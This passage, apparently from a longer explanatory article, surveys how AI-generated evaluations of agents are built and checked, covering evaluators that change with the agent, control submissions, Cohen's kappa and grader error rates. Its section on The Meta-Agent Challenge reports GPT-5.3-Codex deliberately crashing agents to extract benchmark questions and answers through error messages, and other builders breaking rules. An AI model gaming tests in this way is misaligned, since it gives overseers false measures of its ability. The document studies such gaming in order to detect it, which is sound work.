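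The user's request, the permissions, the rules for accepting changes and the instructions for the editor and reviewer stay fixed. The reviewer compares the old and new evaluators on the same attempts twice, swapping their order, and the new one replaces the old only if it wins both times. A change to the agent has to produce a new attempt that beats the alternatives. Benchmark scores and reference answers are not used until the final output is ready.

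The main experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and allowed six attempts per task. AutomationBench has 600 office workflows, τ³ Banking has 97 customer-service tasks, and the researchers chose 133 tasks from GDPval. The GDPval figures are average rubric scores, so they aren't comparable with DUET's, which are win rates against human work.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
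| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Best rival without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator's procedures fixed | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing, complete | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| A different search, guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

The complete system did better than every other system that worked without outside feedback. But letting the evaluator change added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. On AutomationBench, 8.9 of the 14.7 points gained over a single attempt came from making six attempts and choosing among them.

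The Red Queen Gödel Machine was the best-performing alternative to Verify by Doing on AutomationBench and GDPval, but it was tested without its main safeguard, a set of labelled anchors. Lin and colleagues replaced these with whatever the system could observe during the task, because the comparison ruled out external feedback. The comparison is a fair test of methods without labels, but it doesn't show that Verify by Doing would beat the original design.

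A separate test gives clearer evidence that the evaluator improved. Lin and colleagues had the initial and final evaluators choose from the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task, so any difference in pass rate could only come from selection. The final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often.

The acceptance rules rejected 89.3% of the changes to the agent that made results worse. Of the accepted changes that affected results, 77.6% improved them and the other 22.4% made them worse.

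In one sales task, the initial evaluator accepted the agent's claim that a service was unavailable and missed a restriction on replies. The system later added the restriction to both the agent's procedures and the evaluator's criteria, and the next attempt was correct. But in a finance task, the evaluator misread a file's timestamp as a business date and selected an output that failed. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent, evaluator and reviewer may all misread the same evidence, which a fixed acceptance rule can't correct.

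### Why a rising score is weak evidence

When the grader changes along with the agent, scores from different rounds aren't comparable. Suppose the hotel agent scores 70 in the first round and 85 in the last. A developer can find out how much of the rise comes from the agent by scoring both versions of the agent with both versions of the grader.

| | First grader | Last grader |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70 | 80 |
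| Last agent | 74 | 85 |

With either grader held fixed, the agent gained only 4 or 5 points. The other 10 or 11 points came from switching to a more lenient grader. Even the gain of 4 or 5 points may not reflect real improvement if both graders make the same error and the agent has learned to exploit it.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also inflates its score, even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 versions of an agent on 100 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. The highest-scoring version will score about 59% on average, by luck alone. On 100 new tasks, it would score about 50%.

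An external benchmark avoids both problems if the optimiser never uses it to choose between versions. Exploiting the grader's errors then doesn't raise the benchmark score, unless the benchmark has the same errors. The score can still mislead if the benchmark is faulty or tests the wrong thing, but the agent hasn't been optimised to exploit those faults.

### Writing the rubric before the work

AutoSciRub, from August 2026, applies a generated rubric to scientific research and measures the result with other people's tests. According to *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving*, AutoSciRub breaks a vague instruction into separate scientific goals, then consults the literature and the available data to write specific criteria that the agent can check. The agent uses these criteria to plan its experiments, verify its work and revise the parts that fall short.

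Writing the rubric before the report prevents anyone from fitting it to the result. This matters because, in the programming experiments, models that had already seen faulty work tended to write tests that accepted the fault. But a rubric written in advance can omit something important, and the agent will then follow an incomplete plan from the start. Grounding the criteria in the literature and data gives the generator more to work from than the instruction alone.

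The paper reports three average gains:

| Test | What varied | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchClawBench | Three models, all running in Codex | 2.08 points |
| ResearchClawBench | Three agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.95 points |
| AstaBench, 20 tasks | Three agent frameworks | 16.8 points |

*ResearchClawBench* (Xu et al., 2026) bases each of its 40 tasks on a published paper and uses expert-curated rubrics. *AstaBench* contains more than 2,400 problems from across the scientific process, and the 20 tasks were drawn at random from its section on carrying out a whole project. On both benchmarks, an agent earns no credit for satisfying AutoSciRub's criteria unless the work also meets the benchmark's own standard.

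The ResearchClawBench gains are small but not trivial, since the strongest agent averaged only 21.5 points when the benchmark came out. The AstaBench gain is much larger, but 20 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. These averages also combine the effect of the rubric with that of the extra checking and revision, so an agent that revised as much without a rubric might have gained some of the points too.

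### Agents that build and test other agents

An optimiser can go beyond editing instructions and build the whole agent. Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius Code Agent*, describe a "meta-agent" from Meta and Harvard that works in a loop:

1. A developer describes the agent they want, such as one that sorts failed software builds.
2. The meta-agent replies with a form that asks about permissions, tools, time limits and the tasks or tests to use for evaluation. The developer completes and confirms it.
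3. The meta-agent writes the new agent's instructions and connects its tools.
4. It runs the agent on the test tasks and reads the outputs, logs and tool calls.
5. It proposes changes to fix the failures, applies them and repeats the tests until the agent reaches its targets.

The developer's confirmation in the second step is the main safeguard, because everything after it depends on those tests.

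Wong and colleagues used the meta-agent to build their own coding agent. One refinement was an error message for failed edits that shows the closest matching text and how to correct the request. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 51 of 100 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro with the refined tools and 44 with simple ones.

The tests in SWE-Bench-Pro come from the software projects themselves, so this result is better evidence than a score on tests that the meta-agent chose. Still, a difference of seven tasks could be partly luck. The comparison was also against deliberately basic tools, so it doesn't show that the meta-agent builds better tools than a skilled engineer would.

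### What happens to the tests under pressure

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well coding agents build other agents. Each builder had 12 or 24 hours and could test its work on a development set as often as time allowed. The final score came from a hidden test set that the builder could not run. The answers to both sets stayed in a separate container.

The tests came from existing benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rather than from an AI, but the models building the agents were also optimizing for a score. Their agents beat the average score of the human-designed agents in only five of 39 combinations of model and task. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, built software-repair agents that scored 60%, 51% and 22% in three attempts.

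Some builders attacked the test instead. While the researchers were developing the challenge, GPT-5.3-Codex found that the evaluation service returned detailed error messages. It submitted an agent that crashed on purpose and put a question and its answer into the error message. It repeated this until it had extracted all 591 science questions in the development set, with their answers.

An agent that memorised those answers could score 100% on the development set without solving anything. The hidden test used different questions, so memorising the answers did not help there. In the main experiment, an auditing model flagged five runs for cheating, and Lu and colleagues found that the cheating had not raised any of their hidden scores. Three flagged runs by GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than that model's other runs on the same tasks. On mathematics, its flagged run scored 1.7%, and its other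 two runs scored 25% and 38%.

Rule-breaking was more common when honest work was impossible. In a separate trial, the researchers withheld the access key that the new agent needed to call its model, and there were violations in seven of eight runs. The auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight. This is encouraging, but eight runs are a small test of the auditor.

The number of times a builder ran the development test had little relation to its final score, but builders that spent longer between tests tended to do better. Lu and colleagues suggest that the successful builders put more thought into each design. The pattern is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that more frequent testing is enough to improve an agent.

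A builder that also writes its own tests can inflate the agent's score without stealing answers, by making the tests easy or leaving out whatever the agent does badly. Holding back some of those tests would reveal an agent that had memorised particular cases, but not a requirement missing from all the tests. For example, a generator that omitted consent would leave it out of both the held-back tests and the ones used to improve the agent.

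## How can a generated evaluation be checked before anyone relies on it?

A developer can check a generated evaluation in five ways, each of which finds faults that the others miss. Starting with the cheap ones avoids paying people to label runs for an evaluation whose code gives every run the same score.

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code on real traces | Crashes, misread logs, invented data, scores that never vary | Scores that vary but measure the wrong thing |
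| Submit planted faults, empty runs and correct runs | Missing criteria, lenient judges, checks that reject good work | Any kind of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Compare verdicts with human labels | Criteria that conflict with what people want from the agent | Faults that people also overlook, or that are too rare to appear in the sample |
| Compare rankings with evaluations written by other models | Self-bias and the quirks of one generator | Mistakes that the models share, and a pass mark that is too high or low |
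| Compare scores with outcomes in real use | Scores unrelated to what users experience | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

### Running the code on real traces

The evaluation should read the agent's real output and give different scores to different runs. A score of zero should be explained before anyone blames the agent. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an AI agent builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The agent building the benchmark took this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60, and the researchers later had to withdraw their approval of the benchmark. They now check that the numbers of turns, tool calls and tokens look normal before reading any score.

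Traces also show why an agent failed. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, describes a test in which agents fit curves to synthetic data that imitate laboratory measurements. In 11 of its 13 failures, gpt-oss-120b left no results file, and in the other two it produced a wrong fit. Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a frontier model never passes it in many attempts.

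Running the evaluation twice on the same traces shows whether its scores are stable, but stable scores can still be wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 airline and retail runs on τ²-bench. A model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's official scoring only 56.2% of the time. Known errors in the official scoring may explain some of that disagreement.

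Clearer evidence against the judge comes from 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have. The judge passed at least ten of them, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six. A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one occurred caught all 11.

### Control submissions

A control submission is a piece of work whose correct verdict is known in advance. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends checking agent rubrics with control submissions and a pilot with human judges, alongside rules to keep the scoring fair. Steunebrink also classifies rubrics along four axes. For the hotel agent's consent criterion, they could look like this:

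| Axis | Consent criterion |
|---|---|
| Evaluation surface (what is examined) | The messages before the agent calls the book tool |
| Verification mechanism (how it is checked) | A program finds the call, and a judge reads the earlier messages |
| Scoring semantics (how it affects the score) | A failure sets the whole score to zero |
| Criterion origin (where it comes from) | The agent's instructions |

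This description helps in choosing controls. If a criterion examines only the agent's closing message, for example, it needs a control in which that message is false. A set for the hotel agent could include these:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct run | Pass | A criterion is impossible to meet |
| A correct run that ends at a different suitable hotel | Pass | The evaluation accepts only the generator's own solution |
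| An empty run | Fail | The evaluation gives points by default |
| "Your booking is confirmed", with no booking | Fail | The evaluation trusts the agent's account |
| A booking that fits another traveller's request | Fail | The evaluation doesn't compare the booking with the request |
| The right booking, charged before the traveller agreed | Fail | The consent criterion is missing or misread |

Shahidi and colleagues used similar controls on 142 coding tasks. Their grader, GPT-5.5, compares an agent's code with the change that the company's developers originally made. It accepted every original change and rejected every change that only added a comment, belonged to another task or consisted of padding. Incomplete changes are a more demanding control. When the researchers submitted only the first half of a change's files, the grader accepted between 8% and 28% of these submissions, depending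 on the group of tasks.

Another useful check is to try passing the evaluation with a shortcut. In the Hugging Face example, the agent had to fit curves to peaks in the data and report a ratio. A script that only read the peak heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide adds checks on the fitted values.

These controls work only for faults someone has thought of. If the generator also chooses the faults, it will probably leave out the ones its criteria miss. Bloom's test with altered models had a similar limitation, because the hidden instructions and the test used the same description of the behaviour.

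### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose a person plants 20 faults in correct hotel runs and the evaluation catches 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate for faults of this kind could be quite different. The exact 95% interval contains every rate $p$ under which a result this low or this high would not be too surprising. Its ends satisfy

$$P(X \ge 18 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \le 18 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

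where $X$ is the number caught out of 20. This gives $p_{\text{low}} \approx 0.68$ and $p_{\text{high}} \approx 0.99$. The evaluation might miss almost a third of such faults or hardly any.

Twenty cases are enough to show that the evaluation isn't useless, but not that it catches 90% of faults or that it is better than another evaluation that catches 15 of the same 20. If it caught 180 of 200, the interval would run from about 85% to 94%. Even 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate as low as 83%, and the 11 out of 11 for Im's rule is consistent with a rate as low as about 72%.

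The calculation is valid only if the faults are independent and typical of what the agent does wrong. If all 20 faults are versions of a wrong date, catching them is little evidence that the evaluation would catch a failure to get consent. The evaluation also has to be run on the unaltered versions, because one that rejects everything would catch all 20 faults.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

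People should label runs without seeing the generated rubric. Otherwise they may adopt its omissions, and their agreement will show only that they can follow it. In the human review for *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which generates tests for robots and similar systems, at least three people rated each item without knowing which version of the system had produced it. Hiding the version prevents favouritism, but the raters used the same rubric as the model judges, so their ratings can't reveal a flaw in it.

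*TraceDance* (2026) generates agent tests from records of real use. Two people reviewed 100 of these tests, and for 84 of them both confirmed that the source record showed the behaviour the test was meant to cover. On those 84, a panel of model judges agreed with people on pass or fail 81.0% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other, though the panel tended to give higher scores than people did. The reviewers' main complaint about the generated rubrics was that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear.

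Comparing an evaluation's verdicts with human ones is less informative when people disagree with each other. If two people agree on only 80% of runs, some of the evaluation's apparent mistakes will be matters of opinion. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

### How 90% agreement can hide a useless judge

When nearly every run passes, an evaluation can agree with people most of the time without detecting failures. Suppose a person and an evaluation each judge 100 hotel runs:

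| | Evaluation passes | Evaluation fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Person fails | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs. But two judges who each passed 94% of runs at random would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.900 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.11$$

The evaluation caught one failure in six. If half the runs had been failures, the same 90% agreement would have given a κ of 0.80.

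A low κ doesn't always mean a bad judge, though. A judge that catches 90% of failures and accepts 90% of good runs has a κ of 0.80 if half the runs are failures, but about 0.47 if only 6% are. It is therefore better to report κ together with the share of failures caught, the share of good runs rejected, and the counts behind both shares.

Each criterion needs its own agreement figures because a good average can hide poor agreement on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a Gemini judge with reference labels for 100 chatbot conversations. The judge agreed with the labels on factual accuracy 87.0% of the time, with a κ of 0.64. On length, it identified 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

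### How often graders reject a right answer

A grader can fail an agent that did the job correctly. Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested this in *Grading the Grader* on 153 data-analysis questions, each with one number as its answer. A person read every transcript and found that the agent had answered 72 correctly.

| Grader | Right answers recognised | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 of 72 | 12% |
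| Program that first finds the passage most likely to hold the answer | 62 of 72 | 41% |
| The second program, with GPT-4o-mini rechecking its rejections | 70 of 72 | 46% |
| Person | 72 of 72 | 47% |

The first grader would have made the agent seem about a quarter as good as it was. In one case, the agent correctly gave the share of borrowers who owned a home or had a mortgage as 0.61. The second program picked out the number 2, which came from an instruction in the agent's code to round to two decimal places.

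Part of the problem was that the agent tended to end its answers with numbered suggestions for further work. Whenever its answer was missing or unclear, the researchers asked it to reply with only the number. Without that prompt, even the best grader would have recognised only 25 of the 72 right answers.

None of the graders accepted a wrong answer. With no errors in 70 passes, the rule of three (dividing 3 by the number of cases) gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of wrong passes. The human labels may make the graders look slightly more accurate than they are, because one person assigned all the labels and could see the automatic grades.

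Other graders with a reference answer were also too strict. When three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts for Shahidi and colleagues, they called 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed the agent for omitting details that the task description didn't mention. By contrast, Im's judge, which had no correct final state to compare with, was too lenient about forbidden changes. A developer should check for both kinds of error, but look more closely for false failures when the grader has a reference answer and for false passes when it doesn't.

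### Criteria change as people grade

People often don't know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a model's output:

1. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
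2. A model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a judge.
3. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these marks. It reports their coverage (how many of the bad outputs they catch) and their false failure rate (how many of the good ones they reject).

Nine practitioners used EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application. The task involved single outputs rather than agent runs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Users could choose to grade some outputs before writing any criteria, and those who did still revised their criteria later. Some also went back and changed earlier grades.

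A rubric approved in advance should therefore be treated as provisional. A manager might approve "The agent states the total price" and then discover that the agent leaves the tourist tax out of the total. The manager should grade some runs, revise the rubric and regrade those runs with it. The final check needs new runs, because the revised rubric has been fitted to the old ones.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot settle all their criteria before judging outputs. This is a strong claim to base on nine people and one task, and later results only partly support it. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, rubrics that models wrote after seeing sample responses worked much better than those written from the prompt alone. But the human annotators for RubricBench wrote their rubrics without seeing the responses, and most judges using those rubrics still picked the preferred response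 more than 80% of the time. Neither study tested drift directly, because neither observed people revising their criteria.

Some rules shouldn't drift at all. A reviewer who becomes more relaxed about charges without consent after reading 50 pleasant conversations has made a mistake. Strictness can also change while the written criteria stay the same. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition and finding, with the help of a script, that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is only one person's experience, but grading runs in random order and regrading the first few at the end are easy precautions.

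### Comparing with evaluations by other models

Generating a second evaluation with a model from another family can expose self-bias, such as when three models each ranked themselves first on their own translation tests. The comparison needs several agents, because two unrelated rankings of three agents will match by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five agents.

Agreement on the order is also easier when the agents differ widely. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that scores on a generated test of language understanding correlated at 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-made test, across 21 models. That correlation is high, but the test used questions rather than agent tasks, and a developer usually wants to compare two similar versions of one agent.

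An evaluation can rank agents correctly while its individual verdicts are nearly worthless. Shahidi and colleagues deliberately broke their grader in several ways and had it score four Claude models. One version was given only the agent's description of its work, not the code. Its average scores correctly ordered all five pairs of models that the researchers expected to differ, but it passed at least 90% of each model's work. Checking the ranking alone would have missed this fault, which a limit on acceptable pass rates caught.

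Scores can also be higher or lower depending on the judge. On two other benchmarks from the same system, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents identically, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. A developer who switches judges therefore has to reset the pass mark.

### Comparing with outcomes outside the system

The most direct evidence that an evaluation is valid is that its scores predict an outcome people care about but the evaluation didn't measure. Shahidi and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind by trying finished benchmarks on models that weren't used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, as the researchers had predicted. This shows that the benchmarks can detect a general difference in ability, but not that developers would prefer the higher-scoring model's code.

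For the hotel agent, the outcome could be disputed charges. Suppose the evaluation scores 2,000 real bookings without blocking any. Nine of the 1,800 bookings it passes lead to disputes (0.5%), as do six of the 200 it fails (3%). If the verdicts were unrelated to disputes, the bookings it fails would account for only one or two of the 15 disputes on average, so the score seems to help predict disputes.

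Such outcomes arrive late, and the agent can't control many of their causes. They also don't reveal violations that don't bother the user. A traveller who likes the room, for example, may never complain about being charged early. If the company starts blocking bookings that fail the evaluation, it will no longer learn what would have happened to them.

### A procedure for the hotel agent

The steps below combine these checks. The sample sizes are a compromise between cost and precision.

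1. Before opening the generated rubric, the person responsible for the agent writes down what each firm rule means. For example, "confirm" means that the traveller agrees to the hotel and total price before the charge. The same person decides which failures set the score to zero.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on 50 past traces. Someone reads every run that crashed and a few with the highest and lowest scores.
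3. A person chooses 20 faults that cover all the firm rules. A model can insert them into correct runs, but a person confirms that each altered run is really wrong. The evaluation then scores the altered runs, the originals and the other controls.
4. Two people separately label 20 runs without seeing the generated criteria. They discuss their disagreements, compare their reasons with the rubric, revise it and label the runs again.
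5. The developer freezes the rubric and has people label 100 new runs, in random order and without seeing the evaluation's verdicts. Half are runs it passed and half are runs it failed.
6. A model from another family writes a second evaluation. Both evaluations rank the current agent and several deliberately weakened versions of it.

A person has to do the first, fourth and fifth steps and choose the faults in the third. Models and programs can do most of the rest.

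The 100 runs in the fifth step should come from 100 different requests, because runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between runs of the same request was 0.5, five runs of each of 20 requests would be worth only about 33 independent labels, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026), a standard calculation that ignored this correlation suggested that a judge could safely decide 98% of cases alone, but the judge's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resampled sets of tasks. With a suitable correction and a 10% error limit, a small judge trained for the purpose could take over between 30% and 59% of the verdicts.

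Half the labelled runs are ones the evaluation failed, so the results have to be scaled to the full set. Suppose the evaluation passed 900 of 1,000 runs and failed 100. People label 50 of each and find that one of the passes was bad and 40 of the failures were real. Scaled to the full set, that is about 18 missed failures, 80 caught and 20 good runs rejected. The estimated true pass rate is 90.2%, close to the reported 90% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

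The estimated detection rate is 80 out of 98, or 82%. But one bad run in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 11%, which would mean about 96 missed failures and a detection rate of only 45%. If missed failures are serious, the next labels should go to runs that passed. For consent, an even better option is a program that checks every run for an agreement before the charge and sends unclear cases to a person.

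The controls take little enough work to repeat after every change to the agent's instructions, its tools, the trace format, the rubric or the judge. A new judge or a substantial revision of the rubric also calls for another 100 labels. So does optimising the agent against the evaluation, because the agent may have learned to exploit errors that were rare before. Between changes, a person can label 20 recent runs each month. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but it may reveal a new kind of failure to add to the planted faults.
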